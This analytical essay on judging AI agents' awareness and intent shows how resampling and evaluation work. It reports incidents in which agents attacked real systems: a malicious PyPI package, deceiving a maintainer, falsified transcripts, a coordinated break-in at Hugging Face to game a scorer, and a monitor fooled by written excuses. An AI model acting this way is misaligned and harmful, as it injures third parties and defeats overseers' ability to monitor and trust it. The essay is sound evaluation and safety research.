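An agent's confession can be about its act, its awareness or its purpose. The log usually shows whether the agent did it, so the confession matters mainly as evidence of awareness and purpose. Its value as evidence depends on how often agents confess falsely, which may depend on how the question is worded. Suppose agents broke a rule in 100 runs and knew that the rule applied in 20 of them. The invented figures below show how a neutral question ("Were you aware of a rule about this file?") might compare with an accusing one ("Why did you ignore the rule?").

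| | Neutral question | Accusing question |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that knew and admit it | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Agents that didn't know but say they did | 4 of 80 | 32 of 80 |
| Chance that an admission is true | 71% | 33% |
| Chance that a denial is false | 12% | 8% |

The accusing question produces more true admissions, but also so many false ones that each admission is much weaker evidence. The PocketOS agent gave its account after being reproached, so that account may have this problem.

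A denial is weak evidence here under either question, since it lowers the chance that the agent knew from 20% to only 12% or 8%. If agents that knew would always deny it, a denial would be even weaker evidence. An evaluator shouldn't clear an agent on its word, particularly when the agent has something to gain by staying in use.

To estimate the real rates of true and false admissions, an evaluator needs runs where other evidence shows whether the agent knew about the rule. False admissions are fairly easy to measure by asking agents about a rule that wasn't in anything they had read. For true admissions, the evaluator could use runs in which the agent mentioned the rule in its reasoning just before breaking it. But an agent that writes this down may also be more willing to admit it later, so the estimate will probably be too high for agents that didn't mention the rule.

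## Testing motives by editing an agent's situation

Suppose a coding agent deletes a settings file and explains that it took the file for a leftover from an old test. An evaluator with a record of the run can check this explanation by returning to the moment before the deletion, changing the file's date in the folder listing to that morning's, and rerunning the agent from there. If the agent deletes the file as often as it did with the original date, its belief about the file's age probably had little effect on the deletion.

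### How resampling works

Researchers call this **resampling**. It is possible because language models keep no memory between calls. Perrier and Bennett count this against the idea that such agents have goals, but it suits an investigator very well. With the record and the same version of the model, the investigator can put the agent back in the same position hundreds of times, which nobody can do with a human suspect. An experiment goes roughly like this:

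1. **Choose a decision point** shortly before the act. If it comes too early, many reruns will wander off and never reach the choice. If it comes too late, the agent may already have done half the deed.
2. **Rerun the unedited record**, say 50 times. The original run was a single draw, and the act may have been typical or a fluke.
3. **Change one fact** in something the agent reads, and leave the rest of the record alone.
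4. **Rerun the edited record** the same number of times and compare the rates.
5. **Read some of the reruns** to find out whether the agent noticed the change and what it made of it.

If the agent deletes the file in 40 of 50 unedited reruns and in 15 of 50 with the new date, the deletion rate has dropped by 50 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is about 9 points, so chance can't plausibly explain it. A drop of 10 points could easily be due to chance, and the evaluator would need about 200 reruns of each version to tell.

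The fixed-outcome test of Ward and colleagues also edits the agent's situation. It guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent still has a reason to act, which shows what the agent was trying to achieve. Editing a belief leaves the goal in place and changes what the agent believes about a circumstance, such as who owns the file, which shows what the agent was willing to do to reach the goal. This helps with the grades of fault that depend on awareness. Once the listing makes the file's importance unmistakable, an agent that didn't know the file was important should stop, and one that didn't care should continue.

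Edits can mislead, though, because one edit may change two things at once. An evaluator who wants to know whether pressure matters might replace "this release must pass today" with "I'm just playing around with this project". That removes the pressure, but it also suggests that nothing in the folder is worth keeping, and the two effects may cancel out. The agent may also dismiss the new fact, for example by deciding that a note saying "the owner needs this file" must be out of date. And if two reasons are each sufficient, as with Louis's bomb, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both can look irrelevant.

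Someone who tries enough edits to an agent's situation will nearly always find one that makes the bad behaviour disappear, and can then claim that the agent was only confused. It is better to choose edits for which the rival explanations imply different results, and to decide in advance which explanation a change in the rate of bad behaviour would count against.

### The claim that Anthropic withdrew

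On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. It added a fourth in a much longer assessment in September. All four occurred in capture-the-flag exercises, where the agent has to hack into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. No prompt specified which systems were in scope. The incidents covered seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work, and a search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

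In July, Anthropic said that Claude appeared to attack real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. The evidence was that the models kept writing this in their chains of thought. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. It now saw two failings, *biased reasoning* (reading the evidence selectively to justify carrying on) and *recklessness* (a willingness to keep trying to solve the task even when this could do harm).

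If the July claim was right and the models attacked because they thought the targets were simulated, they should have attacked less when they had better reason to think the targets were real.

### Mythos 5 and the malicious package

The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. A document in the exercise indicated that someone at the fictional target regularly installed a Python package that nobody had registered on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Mythos 5 decided to register a package under that name, fill it with code that steals credentials, and wait for someone to install it.

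The model spent many of the run's 1,881 actions getting an account. It tried one email provider after another, searched for a phone number, and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for one. It eventually published the package, and 15 outside machines installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One of them leaked its credentials, which Mythos 5 used to get into that company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

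At action 81 the model wrote that PyPI's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". One action later it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not okay, but then decided it was fairly confident that it was in a simulation. When the scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

Anthropic resampled from two points: action 58, when the model was still exploring, and action 67, when it was about to commit to the upload. The researchers edited what the model had just read to make its surroundings look more real or more fake, for example by adding genuine-looking or fake certificate information. At action 67, evidence that the surroundings were real raised the share of reruns in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The model still went on acting outside its test environment in about 45%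 of reruns, whichever evidence it saw. At action 58 it did so in 74% to 89% of reruns, again with no clear effect from the edits.

At action 67, in the reruns with strengthened evidence, Mythos 5 considered that the target might be real 88% of the time and went ahead 45% of the time. If it had gone ahead only when it didn't consider this, it could have done so in at most 12% of the reruns. If both figures come from the same reruns, it did both in at least 88 + 45 − 100 = 33% of them. In one case, the model noted that this was either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

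One edit did stop Mythos 5 from uploading the package by the original route. When the researchers added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, it never used that route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload the package. So the July claim was partly right. Mythos 5 does seem to avoid targets it is certain are real, but a strong suspicion isn't enough to stop it. That policy leaves the risk with whoever owns the target.

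Even the 0% needs some care, because network tools don't normally report that a host isn't part of an exercise, and the model may have read the added line as a message from the organisers telling it to stop. A control would have been an equally odd and official-looking line unrelated to whether the host was real.

### Evidence of bias

Anthropic took each result that Mythos 5 had received during the incident and showed it on its own, without the rest of the run, to other copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly labelled only 1% of them that way. It had treated 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed whether the rest were real.

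Some of this gap would appear even in a sensible reasoner. The prompt had told the model that it was offline in a simulation. Suppose this made it 99% sure, and that a particular result is four times as likely to come from the real internet as from a simulation. Someone who saw only that result, starting from even odds, should think it 80% likely to be real. The model in the run should start from odds of 1 to 99 and end at 4 to 99, or about 4%, so it could call the same result simulated without being biased.

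But five independent results of this kind would bring the odds to 1,024 to 99 in favour of reality, or about 91%, and Mythos 5 saw hundreds. They weren't really independent, since a single very good replica could explain them all, but the model's confidence that it was in a simulation should still have fallen as the run went on. By its own account, it rose. Anthropic paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to the upload, up to about 88% of answers acknowledged that they might. By action 250 about 15% did, and when the package went out almost none did.

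These answers also depended on factors unrelated to the evidence. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when told its answer was a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. When it gave a risk estimate, such as 10%, and the researchers asked why it was continuing, in 56% of cases it withdrew the estimate and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7% of cases.

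The length of the run seems to have mattered too. Without a reminder to stay within the named systems, the model never stopped. When researchers inserted one, the model stopped in 90% of reruns if it acted straight after reading the reminder, in 55% if it took one turn of its own in between, and in 40% if it took three. Anthropic calls this decline a "momentum effect" and found the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely.

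During the run, the software twice replaced the agent's growing record with a summary, a step called compaction. After the first compaction, the share of answers in which the agent acknowledged real-world impact fell to almost nothing. After the second, it rose from near zero to about 40%. The agent's belief that nothing was real therefore seems to have depended partly on the accumulated text, but compaction does not reliably correct it.

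### Different models, different excuses

An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost access to the target machine in its exercise when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. While looking for the machine, it reached the real internet. It spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was in a sealed replica, so it broke into a neighbouring system. When it later saw the name of a real company, it declared the company out of scope and stopped.

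This model deserves less credit for stopping than the record alone suggests. When Anthropic reran the model from that moment, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, and it never did when the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictitious one. The name therefore made a small difference, and the original run was lucky. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time (1 − 0.945^10). If instead some reruns are likely to stop and most aren't, letting them continue would produce few additional stops. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

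The researchers also wrote the opening words of the model's reasoning. When they wrote that the situation was real, the model always backed off, and when they wrote that it was simulated, it never did. It backed off 14% of the time after a neutral opening, compared with 5.5% with no insertion, which suggests that interrupting the model has some effect whatever the words are.

In the most revealing edit, Anthropic changed the instructions so that the model could end the task without penalty if a fault had made it impossible. When restarted from the point where it found its target gone, the model quit within four turns every time. The fourth incident suggests something similar. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to abort the exercise, but the command didn't work. It tried seven more times, and in between it broke into a third party's machine. Neither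 model seems to have wanted the break-in for its own sake. The fixed-outcome test calls for handing the model the flag, and Anthropic reports no experiment that did this. Still, an agent that quits as soon as it can is unlikely to have been after anything beyond the task.

Claude Opus 4.7 offered a different excuse. After failing against its fictional target, it found a real company with nearly the same name, downloaded its users' data and deleted an account. It wrote that the website was real. Asked whether it was authorised to be there, it said yes 75% of the time, apparently on the theory that the company had an arrangement with the organisers. Anthropic tested both halves of this by editing what the model read:

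| What the researchers added | Only read pages or data | Tried to change data, get round a login or scan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| A registration record showing that the business was years old | 50% | 16.7% | 67% |
| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For Opus 4.7, permission mattered far more than evidence that the situation was real. The percentages are consistent with 48 reruns per row. If so, the standard error of the difference between the first two rows is about 10 points, so the experiment can rule out only a large effect from the extra evidence that the situation was real. The drop to 23% is much too large to be due to chance.

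It is harder to say why the notice worked. It may have corrected a belief about permission, or the model may just obey notices. Any such belief can't have been very firm, because when the researchers asked who had granted the authorisation, the model admitted every time that nobody had. This is weaker evidence than the table, since pointed questions can produce admissions on their own. When nobody raised ownership or permission, only 1.5% of reruns contained any thought about either. That figure is more useful for forecasting, because most real websites don't carry a notice forbidding attacks.

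### Looking inside the models

Resampling shows which facts change what a model does, but not what the model took to be true while it was writing something else, so Anthropic also examined the models' internal activity with two tools. The template lens measures how closely that activity resembles the average activity just before a given word. A natural language autoencoder turns the activity into a paragraph of English meant to describe it.

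When Mythos 5 was writing that its environment was simulated, words such as "probably" and "perhaps" registered at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in matched text. It explicitly called the environment simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of these (19%), an autoencoder description referred to something as real, although the nearby text expressed no doubt that the environment was simulated. For example, the model wrote that it was at a simulated payment page, but the description was of a real one having loaded. Of its 2,430 harmless-sounding replies to follow-up questions, 103 (4%) produced stable descriptions of rationalisation, such as "building a justification for continuing".

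None of this evidence is strong, because the autoencoder can produce false descriptions and the difference on the template lens is small. Anthropic also notes that the 4% may have an innocent explanation. Writing an argument for carrying on involves building a justification for it, so the tool may just be describing the text. It would help to know how often the tool reports rationalisation in honest answers, and Anthropic ran a check of that sort on the internal research model. It found the signal in 10 of 210 replies where the model said it wouldn't touch a real target but carried on with its task, and no reliable signal where the model admitted that the targets were real and stopped. Anthropic took this to suggest that the research model sometimes made up justifications after the fact. It calls the Mythos 5 results inconclusive by themselves and only weakly suggestive of a gap between what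 the model wrote and its internal state.

Anthropic's researchers still put most trust in the chain of thought and in answers to questions, because they have the most experience reading them. This is somewhat surprising, since trust in the chain of thought led to the July mistake. Because they used language models to grade most of the results and couldn't check every grade, they also rely more on differences between conditions than on any single rate, and this rule seems sounder than the first.

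### The British incident

The UK AI Security Institute had a similar incident in the same month. According to its *Incident Report*, published in August, staff ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

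This time the Institute deliberately allowed internet access, to measure what the models could do under realistic conditions. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, but the maintainer refused the code.

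UK AISI gave several causes. The task was hard, a faulty prompt in some runs led the agent to think the task had no legitimate solution, and nobody had told the agents to stay off other people's systems or avoid deceiving anyone. But some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. In August the Institute would not say when the agent had understood that its actions were real, and described the evidence as mixed.

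The agent's reasoning helps to explain the caution. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent concluded that "GitHub is genuinely real", referring to the site that hosts the project, but apparently still treated the developers there as part of the exercise, so its excuse covered only the people.

### Knowing and attacking

In the Institute's full investigation, published on October 23, Järviniemi and colleagues rebuilt the evaluation as a simulation and studied how Mythos 5 behaved and reasoned in it. According to The Indian Express, they gave the model a standard summary of what it had done so far, then either let it continue or asked it whether going ahead would be harmful. They also repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the attack rate did not fall.

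As in the original incident, the model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues judged its justifications for this invalid. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

This is the clearest case in these studies of a model recognising a harm and going ahead anyway, but the evidence comes from comparing copies. If the newspaper has the design right, one copy answered the question and another carried on with the task. The answers show that the model could recognise the harm from the information it had, but not that the attacking copy was thinking about it, since the question may itself have brought the harm to mind. A person who drives off without checking the mirror would also say, if asked, that this was dangerous. An evaluator could make sure the attacking copy had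 the harm in mind by asking it the question and then letting it continue. Anthropic came close to this in its own incident when it asked copies of Mythos 5 that had admitted a risk why they were continuing. The model stopped or scaled back in only 7% of those cases, so drawing its attention to the harm rarely changed what it did.

The Indian Express also reports that Mythos 5 made invalid arguments that its targets were simulated, but none that they were real. A merely confused model should err in both directions, whereas Mythos 5 erred only in the direction that let it continue. Shkolnikov uses the same kind of comparison for lies about trades.

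Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the British run from one point, Mythos 5 started the attack 83% of the time, against 0–13% for three other Anthropic models. But Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in models from other developers. UK AISI had already reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

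### Starting from the beginning

An agent rerun from the middle of a record continues from its earlier actions, so a high rate of bad behaviour may partly reflect a tendency to carry on with what it had started. To avoid this, Anthropic built new scenarios that started from scratch, with an automated auditor simulating the environment and trying to bring out bad behaviour. One was a capture-the-flag exercise that could be solved only by going out of bounds. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or deceiving someone, in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%.

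Anthropic's figures don't quite support its claim that Mythos 5 did worse than all its other production models across the replications. In scenarios about breaking out of a restricted environment, Mythos 5 tried to do so in 59% of runs, but the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried in 70%. Opus 5 tried in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. In a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, no production model attacked.

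In the capture-the-flag scenario, none of the three models did severe harm in a run where it wrote that everything was real. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs, and in the other 24% it accepted that the infrastructure was real but took the people for bots or actors. These beliefs were true, though, because the scenario was a simulation. If the auditor's invented humans wrote like a language model, a model could reasonably have noticed that they weren't real.

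Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model has reasoned that it is in a simulation. This is clearly right for Mythos 5, which also reasoned that it was in a simulation when it was on the real internet. For a model with no such history, a harmful act in an obvious simulation is weaker evidence of misalignment. Acting harmfully in apparent simulations would still be a poor policy, as Anthropic points out, because models can't reliably tell which environments are real.

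### Biased, reckless or something else

"Recklessness" in Anthropic's sense describes conduct, while the Model Penal Code also requires that the actor consciously disregard the risk. Mythos 5 comes close to meeting this requirement when it writes that the target might be real and proceeds, and its answers about harm also suggest conscious disregard. The internal research model is a weaker case. It tested its surroundings at length and got the answer wrong, which looks more like negligence, though replays of its deliberation reached the same wrong answer 75% of the time. Opus 4.7 knew the company was real and hardly thought about permission. Whether that is recklessness depends on whether it was aware that it might not have permission, and almost nothing in its reasoning suggests that it was.

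An honest mistake and momentum are more serious alternatives to "biased reasoning". Anthropic first proposed an honest mistake, but that explanation fits Mythos 5 badly because strong evidence changed what the model said without changing what it did. Momentum explains why reminders wore off so quickly, and it resembles the drift that Arike and colleagues found in long runs, but it can't explain why the model chose the plan in the first place.

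A learned expectation that environments are simulated is harder to rule out. Developers train these models mostly in simulations, so "this is probably fake" is usually correct, and a model could carry the habit onto the real internet without any motive. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts in about 0.025% of training episodes by reasoning, correctly, that a website was only a mock-up. Such a habit would also produce errors in one direction, with real things mistaken for fake ones. However, Mythos 5 called most of the same evidence real when it saw the results outside the run, which counts against this explanation.

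An experiment could separate a habit from a motive by reversing which conclusion lets the model complete its task. The evaluator would keep the prompt and the evidence the same, but make the task count only if the systems were live. A model that has learned to expect simulations should still call the systems simulated and give up. If the model instead reasons toward whatever lets it complete the task, it should start to find the evidence that the systems are live convincing. Anthropic doesn't report such a test, and without it "biased" is a safer term than "motivated", which The Indian Express attributes to UK AISI.

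The written excuse affects monitoring whichever account is right. One of Anthropic's monitors, a model that reads transcripts after the fact, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions, the monitor flagged about half. The reasoning had the opposite effect with the internal research model, where the monitor caught the attack only because the model had written about the harm.

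Anthropic also looked for causes in training and found no single one, but it regrets one decision. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One practised on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where only accepting failure earned a reward. The other didn't, and its training also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. Anthropic released the second version, which employees found much more usable. Weak evidence at the time suggested that the practice tasks made the model lazy, but Anthropic now doubts that they were much to blame. It later trained a copy of a half-finished Mythos 5 on a wider range of such tasks. Graders scored that copy's biased reasoning at about 2.8 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

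## Whose intention it is when many copies act

Suppose a coding agent gets the same task ten times, always with the instruction to leave the settings file alone, and deletes the file in three runs. Whether "the agent" intended the deletion depends on what the term refers to. It could mean a single run, the model's weights (the numbers that training produced, which all ten runs share), the weights together with their instructions and tools, or all ten runs as a group.

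| What has the intention | What 3 deletions in 10 runs amount to | What could prevent more |
|---|---|---|
| A single run | Three agents that may have meant to delete the file, and seven that left it alone | Stopping the run |
| The weights | One model that tends to produce such agents | Retraining or withdrawing the model |
| The weights with their instructions and tools | One policy that deletes the file in roughly 30% of runs | New instructions or fewer permissions |
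| The group | Perhaps three agents acting for all ten | Cutting the runs off from one another |

It is most natural to attribute an intention to a single run, because the agent's plan is in the run's record and usually ends with the run. A verdict on one run can explain the damage it did, but it can't predict future behavior unless it is extended to something that will run again. It also doesn't clear the agents in the other seven runs, since some of them might have deleted the file if the tests had failed once more.

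The weights cause plans like deleting this file to recur, although they contain no plan to delete this particular file. How often such plans recur also depends on the setup the model runs in. After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI measured how often a model broke into infrastructure during the same kind of exercise. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that customers get. A drop that large would take a model from breaking in during 30% of runs to under 0.3%, with the same weights.

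That doesn't make the weights harmless. OpenAI's technical report on the attack describes an agent in training that had to recreate a software library without seeing it. The agent found a way into the place where the library was stored, copied it, and got a reward. Probing of this kind became more common over one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack. Good instructions may therefore suppress a tendency that other instructions would bring back.

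For a decision about deployment, the right thing to judge is the weights with their instructions and tools, because together they make up the policy. In about 30% of runs, the policy produces an agent that deletes the file on purpose, provided that tests on the three runs with deletions support "on purpose". This is clearer than saying that the policy intends the deletion 30% of the time. With only ten runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%.

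All of this assumes that the runs don't affect one another. If the ten agents share a folder, one agent's deletion may get the tests to pass for all of them, and then the other nine have no reason to touch the file. One agent's suggestion could also have prompted the other two deletions. Either way, the rate is much weaker evidence of how many agents were willing to delete the file.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

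In the Hugging Face attack, hundreds of runs did affect one another. The fullest account of their motives is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which does AI safety research.

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a flag. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the tasks have not been solved by any model, and the ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken in the intended way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another, but they all used the same internal software store. One agent found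 that it could create folders in the store. By the evening of July 8 it had concluded that its task was impossible, and it used a folder's name to ask other agents for help.

Other agents found the message and answered in the same way. By July 13, roughly 1,200 agents had used this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the tasks that came up on the board, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved.

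The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits between late July and mid-August. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models and could remove non-public information from their report. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note. The investigation covered seven questions, including the agents' reasoning, concealment and collaboration. It didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it belonged to a wider pattern.

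At first OpenAI gave them a selection of transcripts, about 285 by the second visit, which turned out to hold only around 30% of the activity related to the attack. On the last visit they got nearly all the relevant ones, about 1,300 in total, with the agents' full chains of thought. They tested this set by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the agents that wrote them. They traced 99 to an agent in the set, although for six of these they couldn't find the exact action.

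Two of the limits the investigators state bear directly on motive. The agents had worked out how to falsify their transcripts so that the record showed one command while another ran. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain falsified entries. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but they can't rule out subtler falsifications. An evaluator would normally trust the log of an agent's actions more than its written reasoning, but these agents tampered with the log, and a search found no evidence that they planned to doctor their chain of thought.

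The other limit is that nobody could read 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, in six days. The investigators left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These readers made mistakes, often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying, and may have made its reasoning look better than it was. Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out that the readers lied.

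### The answers or the scorer

All the accounts agree that the agents were trying to pass their tests. They disagree about what the agents wanted from Hugging Face.

In July OpenAI said that its models had gone to Hugging Face because they inferred that it might host solutions to ExploitGym. In its August report, OpenAI repeated that the agents tried to cheat "by finding the solutions online". The agents' choice of files is consistent with this explanation, since they downloaded private archives from CyberGym, a similar benchmark with many of the same tasks.

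Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before anyone had connected the attack to OpenAI, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account, later told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do. The article also describes the agents as looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. According to Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets whose names suggest they contain ExploitGym or CyberGym challenges and solutions.

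The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer, the program that would mark their tests, worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They didn't hand it in because they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't got the flag in the intended way. They hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face would show how to fool the scorer. But as far as the investigators know, OpenAI didn't run this check, and the calculated flags would have passed.

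This comes close to a natural version of the fixed-outcome test. The agents already had the flags and still kept looking, so the flags alone can't explain the attack. Many were also confident that their task was impossible, which gave them little reason to look for a proper solution. The five datasets don't help decide between the accounts, because an agent would have opened the same files whether it was looking for a solution or for traces of the scorer.

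The agents' stated motives were more mixed. The investigators had an AI reader label the reasons that 100 agents gave when they joined the attack during its busiest hour. It labeled 97 agents as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 as wanting a solution or the records of other runs. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or records for about 30. Wijk and colleagues didn't check the labels closely and found the two motives hard to tell apart. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped that something useful would turn up.

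In August, Fortune (2026) described the break-in as an effort to cover up the cheating. That is right if it means hiding the cheating from the scorer, but the searches found only rare and weak signs that agents were trying to hide anything from people. The clearest examples were aimed at Hugging Face, where agents gave malicious changes harmless-sounding descriptions. Fortune's earlier suggestion that the models may not have considered this cheating doesn't fit the transcripts well. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and one continued because "task impossible, peers doing it".

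Keeping solutions off the internet would remove most of the temptation if the agents were after solutions, but not if they were after the scorer. In that case, the systems most at risk next time would be the ones that run and mark the tests. Agents attacked those systems too, trying from July 9 to get OpenAI's own systems to replace a test target with one they controlled.

An evaluator could separate the motives by resampling, giving some copies a working solution and others an accurate description of the scorer, then seeing which stayed away from Hugging Face. After the attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model that mattered most, so investigators couldn't question it, and for now this experiment would be hard to run on it. The experiment would have to use GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for only about one participant in 20.

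### The agents that held back

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. Wijk and colleagues describe one that refused, reasoning that another agent's activity was malicious and that it should stay away. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk. A third asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access, and a reply vetoed the idea as social engineering. The veto appeared under the name of the agent that had posted the stolen Hugging Face credentials.

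Three to six agents considered telling a human what was going on, and none did.

These cases are a problem for anyone who attributes the attack to the weights. The agent that refused was almost certainly running on one of the same two models as the agents it refused to join. An evaluator would clear the agent's run but would not, and should not, clear its weights, because the same weights produced hundreds of attackers in similar circumstances.

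### A joint plan, similar plans or a few planners

When it starts to rain in a park, everyone may run to the same shelter without planning to do so together. The philosopher John Searle used this example to show that people can do the same thing at the same time without sharing an intention. The attackers could also have acted alike without a shared intention, because they had the same weights and the same false belief about the scorer, and most had the same kind of impossible task.

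Bratman extended his theory of planning to small groups in the 1990s, and his account sets out what would be missing. For two people to share an intention to paint a house together, each must intend that they paint it, and that they do so because of both their intentions and with detailed plans that fit together. If one insists on red and the other on blue, their plans don't fit. All this must also be out in the open between them. They can have quite different reasons for painting.

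Some teams on the board seem to meet these conditions. One team had put a replacement for a test target in shared storage, where only one member was supposed to make changes. The file vanished and that member went silent. A teammate with a spare copy weighed breaking the rule against leaving the file missing. It announced a countdown so that others could object, and uploaded its copy when nobody did. The missing member later returned, thanked it and left the copy in place. Each agent openly adjusted its part to the other's for a shared aim.

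It's harder to say this about all 700 attackers. Agents did write about the "collective" and their "peers", and some risked failing their own task to help them. They set up scripts that would report to the board how the scorer worked after they had handed in their task, when they could no longer benefit. Usually, though, the agents who helped had little to lose. Recruiters looked for agents that were nearly out of budget or believed that the scorer would fail them anyway. The agent that invented these scripts deleted its own just before finishing, because it thought the risk to its task was too high.

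Coordination across the whole board was also patchy. Agents had rules for vetoing one another's plans, but one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead with something risky. Bratman intended his account for small groups without bosses, and little of it applies to hundreds of agents, many of which joined without knowing how the attack would help.

Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011), ask instead when a group is an agent in its own right. It has to form beliefs and aims as a group, keep them reasonably consistent and act on them. This takes some procedure, because adding up the members' opinions can produce contradictory views. Suppose three agents agree that an attack makes sense if and only if the scorer reads transcripts *and* Hugging Face holds information about the scorer. One accepts both claims, one accepts only that the scorer reads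 transcripts, and one accepts only that Hugging Face holds the information. Each claim has a majority of two to one, yet two agents reject the attack. The group will therefore attack if it votes on the reasons, but not if it votes on the attack itself. It needs a rule for choosing between these methods before it can have a view of its own.

The board had nothing like this for the decision to attack Hugging Face. The investigators report no point at which the board made that decision. About 20% of the agents were taking part when one of them showed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server, and the others switched to the attack over the next several hours. The board did have some continuity. Its founder passed its notes to a successor with the same task and a much larger budget, so projects continued after the runs that began them had ended. That makes the board more like a group agent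 than a crowd is, but much less like one than a company or a court.

The remaining possibility is that a few agents planned and the rest followed. The founder's successor sent hundreds of assignments, around 10% of all those on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. But it wasn't one of the main coordinators of the attack, and only 25 of the 100 agents in the busiest hour joined because of an assignment or a division of labour. Two other agents handed out much of the work once the attack was under way. All 11 leading coordinators had stopped running by early July 12, and the attack faded. This doesn't show that the attack depended on them, because a large share of the other agents stopped at the same time and Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13.

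The evidence best fits a mixture of individual and joint intentions. Most agents decided individually to join the attack, for similar reasons, after seeing what others had done. Within it, a few coordinators divided up the work, and some small teams had joint plans. The agents may also have been willing to help partly out of habit. OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate with other agents and found that training had also reinforced improvised ways of communicating, even when the official tool for this was switched off. An agent with that history might treat a request from the board much as it treats an instruction from a user.

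### What an evaluator should report

If the runs were independent, the evaluator can report how often the policy broke the rule and, separately, what the agent intended in the runs that broke it. For the settings file, this might be "the file was gone after 3 of 10 runs, and in all three the agent had deleted it to get the tests to pass". The evaluator can identify the policy by its weights, instructions and tools, since naming only the model would leave out the instructions and tools, which are easier to change than the weights.

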